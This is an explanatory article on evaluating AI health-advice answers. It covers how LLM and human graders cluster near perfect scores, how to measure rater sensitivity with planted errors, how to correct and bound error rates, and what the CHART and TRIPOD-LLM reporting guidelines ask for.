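The grader's prompt usually contains the question, the response, the criterion and a description of each step on the scale. The grader writes a short assessment and then a number, which a program extracts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave its graders a ten-point scale on which a 10 required "perfect honesty, truthfulness, and accuracy with no hallucinations".

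A researcher can add a reference answer to the prompt, so that the grader mainly has to compare two texts. Without one, the grader has to rely on what it learned in training, which may include the same mistakes that the graded models learned. In the earlier example of two responses that repeat a withdrawn recommendation, a grader trained on the old guideline would probably miss the error, but it could detect the conflict if the prompt included the new guideline. A reference doesn't help with claims it doesn't cover, and long responses often contain such claims.

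Other designs fall in between. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) told their graders to solve a mathematical problem themselves before judging someone else's solution. In *YESciEval*, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) gave their graders the abstracts each answer was supposed to summarise.

Graders without a reference answer often score one response at a time. Girrbach and colleagues argue that they then give generous ratings because most responses seem strong in isolation. A fluent, relevant answer with no obvious fault fits the description of the highest ratings, and nothing in the prompt shows what a better answer would have included. A grader given two correct responses together can detect that one omits something useful, but may give that response full marks when scoring it alone.

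### High marks and frequent ties

Girrbach and colleagues tested 12 open-weight graders (models anyone can download), including three trained specifically for grading. The graders scored preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, rating every response ten times. The preferred responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10. But some graders, including Qwen2.5 72B and Selene-1, also gave the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8.

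GPT-4 chose between the two responses, possibly for reasons other than truth, so a rejected response is not necessarily wrong. The ties are more informative. The table shows how three of the graders scored each pair, calculated from the rates at which they agreed with GPT-4.

| Grader | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
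| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-point scale produced fewer ties, but that is useful only if the new differences go the right way. For Llama, most of them did. For InternLM, the pairs that were no longer tied split almost evenly between the preferred and the rejected response, as they would if the grader had tossed a coin. (The ten-point prompt, as published, describes ten steps but asks for "an integer between 1 and 5", which may have confused some graders.)

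The scores were also unstable. When grading the same response repeatedly, even the most consistent graders gave their usual score only 70% to 80% of the time. Girrbach and colleagues therefore tried averaging the possible scores, weighted by the grader's probability of writing each one. If a grader has a 60% chance of writing a 9 and a 40% chance of writing a 10, the weighted score is 9.4, whichever number it writes. Across ten sets of paired responses, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy from 76% to 80% but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%.

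Automated scores can also cluster below the top of the scale. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that LLMs had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings on criteria including novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research also rated the hypotheses on the same nine-point scale. The experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the LLMs gave almost everything upper-middle scores. Encouraging the LLMs to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points, so a researcher whose automated grader gave every answer a 5 may not learn much by asking it to be stricter.

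No LLM's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' on any criterion. This may be partly because experts disagree with each other. Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers of conference submissions agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. Judging whether an idea is promising is also different from judging whether an answer is correct, and the LLMs came closest to the experts on the probability of being true, the criterion most like correctness.

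### Can a generous grader still find errors?

Son and colleagues gave graders a harder test with known answers. They collected 70 research-level mathematics questions, each with nine solutions by LLMs, five wrong and four correct, and one correct solution by an expert. Four open-weight models graded the solutions from 1 to 10. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used most of the scale, but the scores from Qwen3-30B, and especially from the larger Qwen3-235B, clustered near 10.

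All four models graded the same solutions with the same prompt, and half of those solutions were wrong, so the bunching of scores must have come from the Qwen3 graders. Each Qwen3 grader scored 53% of the wrong solutions above its average for the question.

Yet the generous graders were nearly as good at ranking solutions. A correct solution outscored a wrong one in 69% of pairs for Qwen3-235B and 71% for GPT-OSS-120B, counting ties as half. Each grader scored every solution 64 times, and averaging those scores probably revealed small differences near 10 that a single score would have hidden.

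In signal detection theory, these percentages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.7 for Qwen3-235B and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-120B. The two graders were about equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but had different thresholds for taking marks off. At a d′ of 0.8, a grader that faults only 1% of right solutions catches about 6% of wrong ones. Graders would probably do better on common medical questions, because in this study they were much worse at telling right from wrong on problems that were harder for them to solve.

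Presentation seems to have affected the scores too. GPT-OSS-120B gave only 44% of the experts' correct solutions a score above its average for the question. Son and colleagues suggest that LLM graders give too much weight to length and conventional formatting, while experts often write tersely.

Their alternative is to show a model the solution as a worked example and count how often it then solves related problems with known answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 71% to 80%. They also examined 112 wrong solutions that did badly on this test but that GPT-OSS-120B, as a grader, had scored above average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to check the argument. The method is hard to apply to a patient's question, which seldom comes with related problems that a computer can mark.

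D'Souza and colleagues tested whether LLM graders detect when a good science answer has been made worse. Four open-weight LLMs answered 421 research questions using the abstracts of relevant papers, then graded the answers from 1 to 5. To test the correctness score, the researchers added a sentence to each answer, either from an answer to another question in the same field or from a news report about Olympic basketball. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest grader, still gave the answers with basketball news an average correctness score above 4.

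This result gives little evidence about how often Llama would miss a false scientific claim. "Correctness" meant that the answer represented the abstracts faithfully, and the added sentence was irrelevant rather than false. A human rater might also take off only one mark for a stray sentence in an otherwise faithful summary.

The researchers then trained Llama in three ways. Training on existing grades for the unaltered answers made it even more generous. Adding a second stage that rewarded low scores for corrupted answers made it too harsh. When the second stage included both good and corrupted answers, Llama gave relatively high scores to the good answers, about 3 to answers corrupted with a sentence from the same field, and about 1 to answers corrupted with sports news. The training had rewarded roughly these scores for the same kinds of corruption, so Llama may have learned to spot sentences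 that don't belong, which would not necessarily help it notice a wrong dose.

Most of these graders date from 2025 or earlier, and none is among the strongest current models, which would probably detect more errors. But more capable graders may not score less generously. Qwen3-235B's scores were more tightly bunched than those of the smaller Qwen3-30B.

### Two graders with the same instructions

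How a grader interprets the criteria can matter as much as what it knows. Dinc and Ardic had four models answer 40 invented cases about treating diseased blood vessels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then graded all the answers with the same instructions, giving up to 2 points on each of six criteria, so a model could earn up to 480 points.

| Model graded | Points from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Points from GPT-4o |
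|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 |

Claude's scores put Gemini close behind the leaders, while GPT-4o's put it last. Gemini had 15 times given an answer that belonged to a different patient. Claude tended to give these answers partial credit for good clinical reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost nothing on several criteria. Dinc and Ardic arrived at this explanation after seeing the scores, and they had no human graders to settle which LLM graded more accurately. For a doctor who needs to know whether an answer is right for a particular patient, GPT-4o's interpretation is safer.

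GPT-4o gave Llama more points than Claude did, so it was not simply the stricter grader. Each grader also scored the other's answers above its own.

Similar totals can hide disagreement. The two graders gave Claude's answers 441 and 446 points, but the ICC across the 40 answers was only 0.05, so they hardly agreed on which ones deserved to lose marks. (As with human raters, an ICC near the ceiling is hard to interpret because the scores vary so little.)

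### Is it the grader or the material?

In the mathematics study, graders differed on the same material. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, compared how the same graders scored different material. They collected more than a million scores from Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two versions of Qwen2.5, in 27 languages. Most of the datasets contained reference texts, which are human-written examples of good translations, summaries and answers.

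Reference translations and answers scored above 4.5 out of 5 on average. On translations in English, French, German and Spanish, terminology ratings averaged between 4.97 and 5.00, with variance very close to zero. The texts may have been good, or the graders may give almost everything a 5.

To check, Mehrabi and colleagues had some of the same graders score the output of real AI systems, and those scores varied more. The reference texts averaged so close to 5 that scores could hardly spread except downwards, so the system outputs probably scored lower too. If the graders had simply given top marks out of habit, the scores would have been just as uniform for both kinds of text. The difference therefore suggests that the reference texts got such uniform scores largely because they were all good.

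The translation scores support the same conclusion. Differences between languages accounted for 32.5% of the variance in these scores, but this fell to 3.0% when the researchers removed the one dataset of machine translations, whose quality varied by language.

A wider spread does not prove that the graders found the real errors, because random scores would spread out too. On the machine translations, the graders' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.22 and 0.46, so they contained some information about quality, but not much. The scores also depended on the prompt. With a plain request for a score, Gemma gave reference answers an average of only 2.29, far below the other graders, but its scores were in line with theirs under other prompts. A researcher who used only the plain prompt with Gemma would have seen no ceiling.

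### Correcting for a grader's known errors

If researchers know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the share of responses it passes as correct. Suppose that a share θ of the responses are really right. Let q1 be the share of right responses that the grader passes, and q0 the share of wrong responses that it marks down. (In the terms used earlier, q0 is the sensitivity and q1 is one minus the false alarm rate.) The grader passes most of the right responses and some of the wrong ones, so on average

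observed share correct = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening tests:

θ = (observed share correct + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If a grader passes 90% of responses, catches half of the wrong ones and passes 98% of the right ones, then θ is (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.98 − 1), or about 83%. The estimated error rate is therefore 17%, rather than the 10% of responses that the grader failed.

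When the observed share is 100%, the formula becomes

θ = q0 / (q0 + q1 − 1)

| Share of wrong responses caught (q0) | θ if q1 is 100% | θ if q1 is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 106% |
| 50% | 100% | 111% |
| 10% | 100% | 200% |
| 0% | undefined (0/0) | not usable |

If the grader never faults a right response, the corrected share is 100% whether it catches 90% of errors or 10%. If it sometimes faults right responses, the corrected share is above 100%, which is impossible. This happens because a grader that faults 5% of right responses should fault about 5% of all responses even when every one is right, but this grader faulted none. With 30 responses, that could be luck, or q1 could be higher for these responses than the researchers thought. Either way, they would have to cut the estimate to 100%. In the last row, the grader is no better than chance, so no correction can work.

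The correction therefore never turns a perfect score into a lower estimate, but q0 does change the uncertainty. If 30 independent responses all pass, the lowest pass rate compatible with that result is 90.5%. With q0 = 0.5 and q1 = 1, the formula converts that rate into a 19% upper bound on the error rate, the same as for human raters who catch half of the wrong responses.

Researchers can measure q0 only on wrong answers. Suppose they compare a grader with experts on 200 responses, of which 190 are right and 10 are wrong. A grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 95% of the time, but its q0 is zero. Someone who mistook the 95% for q0 would calculate from 30 perfect scores that the error rate is at most 10%, when those scores actually put no limit on it. Ten wrong answers are also too few for a precise estimate. If a grader catches nine of them, its q0 could still be as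 low as 61% at 95% confidence.

The wrong answers must also resemble the errors the model is likely to make, and this matters more when an automated grader scores a large sample. If a grader catches half of the wrong doses in a test (q0 = 0.5) and then passes all 3,000 responses in a study, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.2%. But if 3% of the responses repeat a withdrawn recommendation that the grader also learned in training, its q0 for that error may be zero. The true error rate is then at least 3%, and scoring another 3,000 responses would not reveal it.

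## How can evaluators find out why every score is perfect, and what should they report?

The table lists six further checks that evaluators can run to find out why every score is perfect, and the result each would probably give under each of the four explanations.

| Check | Responses needed | Answers are right | Questions were easy | Scale is too coarse | Raters missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
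| Planted errors, from glaring to subtle | Altered copies | Raters find most | Raters find most | Raters find most | Raters miss many, especially subtle ones |
| New blinded raters with sources to hand | Same ones | No errors | No errors | No errors | Errors appear |
| Error counts or a finer scale | Same ones | No errors | No errors | No errors, but finer scores spread out | Errors may appear on closer reading |
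| Side-by-side comparison | Same ones | No factual conflicts | No factual conflicts | Clear preferences among correct answers | Answers may contradict each other |
| Harder and more local questions | New ones | Scores stay high | Scores fall | Scores stay high | Scores may stay high despite more errors |
| Repeated responses to the same question | New ones | Facts stay the same | Facts stay the same | Facts stay the same but detail varies | Repeats may contradict each other |

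The last two checks are easier to run during the original study than months later, when the company may have replaced the model.

Perfect scores could mean that the answers are right or that the questions were easy. Under both explanations, the 30 responses in the invented study contain no errors, so only harder questions can distinguish them. Suppose the study's ten questions were ones that patients often ask about type 2 diabetes. Evaluators could add a harder question about how failing kidneys affect the dose of a drug, and a local one about which glucose monitors a particular country's health service pays for. But raters who miss errors could give these answers full marks too, so it makes sense to test the raters first.

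Comparing answers side by side can expose errors as well as differences in quality. The invented study has three models and ten questions, which gives 30 pairs of answers. If one model tells patients to take a drug before meals and another tells them to take it afterwards, at least one is probably wrong, and the raters know what to look up. Comparing repeated responses from one model can expose errors in the same way. Neither check reveals a mistake that appears in every answer.

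New raters can find such a mistake if they have the current guidelines in front of them. They should not know that the first panel gave only fives, or they may expect to find nothing. If they found the two withdrawn recommendations from the earlier example, the upper bound on the true error rate would be 19.5%, assuming independent responses and no further missed errors.

### Testing the raters with planted errors

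To measure sensitivity, the evaluator puts known mistakes into copies of correct responses and mixes them with unaltered ones. The raters who scored the study have to take this test, since another panel might catch more or fewer of the mistakes. They may remember responses they have already read, so it is best to plant the mistakes before the study starts. An evaluator who runs the test later can use responses to similar questions.

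Planted errors should include the kinds that models make. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested LLMs as reviewers of research manuscripts. Its examples that would also work in health answers include a changed number, a reversed trend and an overstated claim, such as "performs comparably to prior methods" becoming "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

Suppose the evaluator in the invented study plants one error in each of 20 responses. An error counts as found only if at least one of the two raters takes marks off and names it. (Otherwise a rater could get credit for objecting to something else.)

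| Planted error | Example | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed effect | Metformin raises blood glucose | 5 of 5 |
| Wrong number | Ten times the usual dose | 4 of 5 |
| Overstated claim | A drug that lowers the risk of stroke "prevents strokes" | 2 of 5 |
| Outdated advice | A recommendation that a newer guideline withdrew | 1 of 5 |

The raters found 12 of the 20 planted errors, so their estimated sensitivity is 0.6. Dividing the earlier bound by 0.6 raises it from 9.5% to about 16%. But 0.6 is an average over four kinds of error. If the models' real errors are all overstated claims and outdated advice, of which the raters found only three in ten, the bound is about 32%. The terminology ratings need their own planted errors, such as "gluconeogenesis" in a sentence that describes glycogenolysis.

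Grading the errors by severity shows where the raters begin to miss them. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 AI conference papers. An LLM mapped each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and contradictions more steps away from a main claim were treated as less severe. Automated review systems found the less severe ones less often. For a chatbot's health advice, possible harm to a patient would be a more natural measure of severity.

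Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. When human raters examined 50 of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues had planted, they judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. The review systems also did worse on real mistakes in withdrawn papers. Like the errors in the clinical notes described earlier, a planted contradiction conflicts with something else in the text, but a real error may not. Evaluators can also plant only errors they know about, so the test leaves out any misconception they share with the raters. Real errors from other models' answers are a useful supplement, though someone must first have recognised them as errors.

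The test can make raters more alert. If 20 of the 50 responses in a session contain planted errors, the raters will probably start looking for them after the first few. Spreading the errors over several sessions would make the test more like ordinary rating.

### How uncertain is the sensitivity?

With only 20 planted errors, the sensitivity estimate of 0.6 is rough. Finding 12 of them is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 39%, which would put the bound for 30 responses at 24%. The guaranteed confidence in that bound is only 90%, because it combines two limits that each have a 5% chance of being wrong. Using 97.5% limits for both raises the guaranteed confidence to 95% and the bound to 32%.

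If the raters had found all 20 errors, the evaluators could conclude with 95% confidence only that the raters' sensitivity was at least 86%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allows for the same uncertainty when an automated scorer appears to have perfect sensitivity. In its comparison of two experimental conditions, correcting for the scorer's mistakes reduced the difference from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. With only 48 checked items per condition, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

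Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general formula for an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the scores and the grader's error rates. The mathematics also applies to human raters. (Their "specificity" corresponds to sensitivity here, because they treat a correct response as the positive result.)

Their formula works poorly when every score is perfect because it multiplies the uncertainty about the raters' sensitivity by the square of the estimated error rate, which is then close to zero. Suppose the raters in the invented study also passed 20 responses that the evaluator had verified as correct. The formula gives a bound of 15.2% if they found 12 of 20 planted errors and 15.0% if they found 600 of 1,000, although the second test measures sensitivity far more precisely. The separate exact limits are safer here.

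### Counting errors instead of giving a rating

A rating of 5 does not show what the rater checked. To count errors, the rater must look for particular faults and describe each one, so someone else can check the judgment.

Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, combined counts with ratings. They took background questions from 25 systematic reviews, such as how a disease develops without treatment, and had 2023 models answer them. Two raters counted the contradictions, factual errors and hallucinations (including references that do not exist) in each answer, and rated its structure from 1 to 5.

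The structure ratings averaged 4.48. An answer about migraine got a 5 for structure, yet it cited three publications that neither the raters nor a research librarian could find. In the published table, seven of the 25 answers have at least one fault of the three kinds, and four of those seven got full marks for structure. Structure ratings don't measure correctness, so raters scoring correctness might have marked these answers down. But readers who saw a 3 for correctness still would not have known that the problem was untraceable references.

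Counting faults still requires judgment, and the two raters agreed on 80% to 90% of the counts before discussing their results, depending on the kind of fault. The table lists three contradictions, but the text describes only one. For another of the three, the table's explanation is "Lack of quantitative data", which sounds more like an omission. Readers can spot such problems because Hempel and colleagues both counted and described the faults.

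Defining error categories in advance makes error counts more consistent. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study of AI-written documents for patients leaving hospital, uses one form to record both quality ratings and errors in seven set categories. These include factual errors, omissions, contradictions and language that is ambiguous or too simple to be safe.

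A result such as "no errors in 30 responses" is more informative if the evaluator also reports how many claims the raters checked and against which sources. For example, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 191, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management.

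### Repeated rounds and the strictest score

More raters and more rounds of scoring can increase sensitivity, but the result depends on how the researchers combine the scores. *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines* (Zhao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 150 questions about Chinese medicine, in English and Chinese. Experts who did not know which model had written each response scored accuracy from 1 to 5 in four rounds, with 24 hours between rounds. The paper does not make clear whether they scored every response four times or divided the responses among the rounds.

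For 110 of the questions, five experts rated each response and the majority score counted. If four or more experts disagreed with the answer, the researchers used the lowest score instead. The experts agreed fairly well on these questions (Fleiss' kappa was 0.698).

A majority rule and a lowest-score rule have very different effects. Suppose each of five raters independently catches 40% of wrong responses and faults 5% of right ones.

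| Final score | Wrong responses marked down | Right responses marked down |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's score | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 32% | 0.1% |
| Lowest of five | 92% | 23% |

When most raters miss an error, taking the majority score makes the response less likely to lose marks. It also allows a paper to report 5.00 ± 0.00 even though some raters objected, so researchers who use this rule should publish the individual ratings. Taking the lowest score catches far more errors, but in a study of 30 correct responses it would mark down about seven. A sensible compromise is to check a response against sources whenever any rater gives it a low score, and then settle the final score.

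In the invented study, all 60 correctness ratings are fives, so every rule gives the same result. Another round with the same raters might catch errors they missed through haste, but it would not help them spot conflicts with a guideline they have never read.

### Planning the sample size backwards

Instead of choosing a convenient number of questions and calculating the bound afterwards, an evaluator can start with the error rate that the study needs to rule out. If p is that rate and s is the raters' sensitivity, the number of independent responses needed, all with perfect scores, is

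n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps)

rounded up.

| Error rate to rule out | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |

Showing that a model's true error rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 error-free responses from that model, even if the raters catch every error. Each response should answer a different question. To show the same for each of three models, raters would have to read 897 responses.

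A good model can easily fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% meets the standard but has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 responses right. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. With 473 responses, an evaluator can allow one error and still rule out an error rate of 1%. The evaluator has to choose between these plans before seeing any scores.

The raters' time limits how many responses a study can check. Hempel and colleagues report that checking one answer took between 10 and 60 minutes. At that pace, one rater would need 5 to 30 hours for 30 responses and 50 to 299 hours for 299, so many studies will have to settle for a looser bound on the error rate.

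Evaluators should also plan how many errors to plant when they test the raters. To show a sensitivity of at least 90% with 29 planted errors, the raters must find all of them. In the invented study, the raters found 12 of 20, so the lower limit on their sensitivity was about 39%. If they had found 60 of 100, it would have been about 51%.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Two checklists cover much of what readers need to judge a perfect result. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) introduced one of them, CHART, in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. It has 12 items and 39 subitems. They first reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details of how the researchers questioned the chatbot, such as the date or the number of chat sessions.

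CHART recommends that authors identify the model version and the dates of the queries, and publish the prompts and all the responses. Authors should also define the reference standard for a successful answer, explain how they chose the sample size, describe the evaluators, and state whether the evaluators were blinded. If responses depart from the reference standard, authors should explain how. Publishing the responses is especially valuable for a study with perfect scores, because other experts can then look for errors that the raters missed.

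*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of healthcare research than CHART. Under TRIPOD-LLM, studies of long answers to questions should report measures of quality that include the presence and types of errors. They should also report the raters' instructions and agreement, and discuss statistical uncertainty and how far the results generalise. CHART has no separate entry for any of these.

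Neither checklist includes the raters' sensitivity, so a study could comply with both and report perfect scores and perfect agreement without any evidence that its raters would have noticed an error. Both guidelines also state that they are not tools for judging a study's quality.

Following these guidelines would still improve many papers. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies of kidney medicine, applied TRIPOD-LLM and found that authors often left out details of the model and the prompts. Both guidelines are due for regular updates, so authors should check for the current version.

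### Two ways to report the same scores

An overstated report of the invented study might read:

> All three models showed perfect scientific accuracy and terminology (5.00 ± 0.00). The experts agreed completely, which confirms that the ratings are reliable. The models were equally accurate and are suitable for educating patients with diabetes.

The data support something more like this:

> On 2 March 2026, three models each answered the same ten common patient questions once. Two diabetes specialists, blinded to the models' identities, gave all 30 responses 5 out of 5 for correctness and terminology. Because the scores do not vary, they cannot rank the models, and kappa and the ICC are undefined. In a separate test, the raters found 12 of 20 planted factual errors (60%; 95% lower limit 39%), but only 3 of 10 overstated claims and outdated recommendations. At a sensitivity of 60%, the 95%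 upper bound on the true error rate for such questions is 16% if the 30 responses are independent and 43% if they amount to ten independent tests. Neither bound allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity. The study did not test whether the raters notice misused terms, or how the models handle harder questions, follow-up questions or repeated requests.

The overstated version's phrase "perfect scientific accuracy" means that the responses contain no errors, but the study observed only that two raters recorded none. The second version describes what the raters did, how many planted errors they found, and which kinds they tended to miss. A reader worried about outdated advice can then see that the scores are weak evidence that the advice is current.

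Complete agreement between raters does not confirm reliability when every response received the same score. The second version also leaves out AC1 and AC2 because they would add nothing to the statement that both raters gave only fives.

A tie on only ten questions each doesn't justify "equally accurate", because the models' true error rates could still differ widely. The two bounds in the second version show how much uncertainty the small sample leaves. The 43% bound also applies to any single model.

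The claim that the models are suitable for educating patients goes furthest beyond the data. Nobody tested whether patients understood the answers or what they did after reading them, and ten common questions leave out most of what patients ask. Some recent papers state such limits. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which followed CHART, applies its findings only to responses from a defined period and warns against reading them as permanent rankings. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* put 61 questions to five chatbots and detected no overall difference in safety, but concludes that this does not establish equivalent safety. It also reports that every chatbot produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content.
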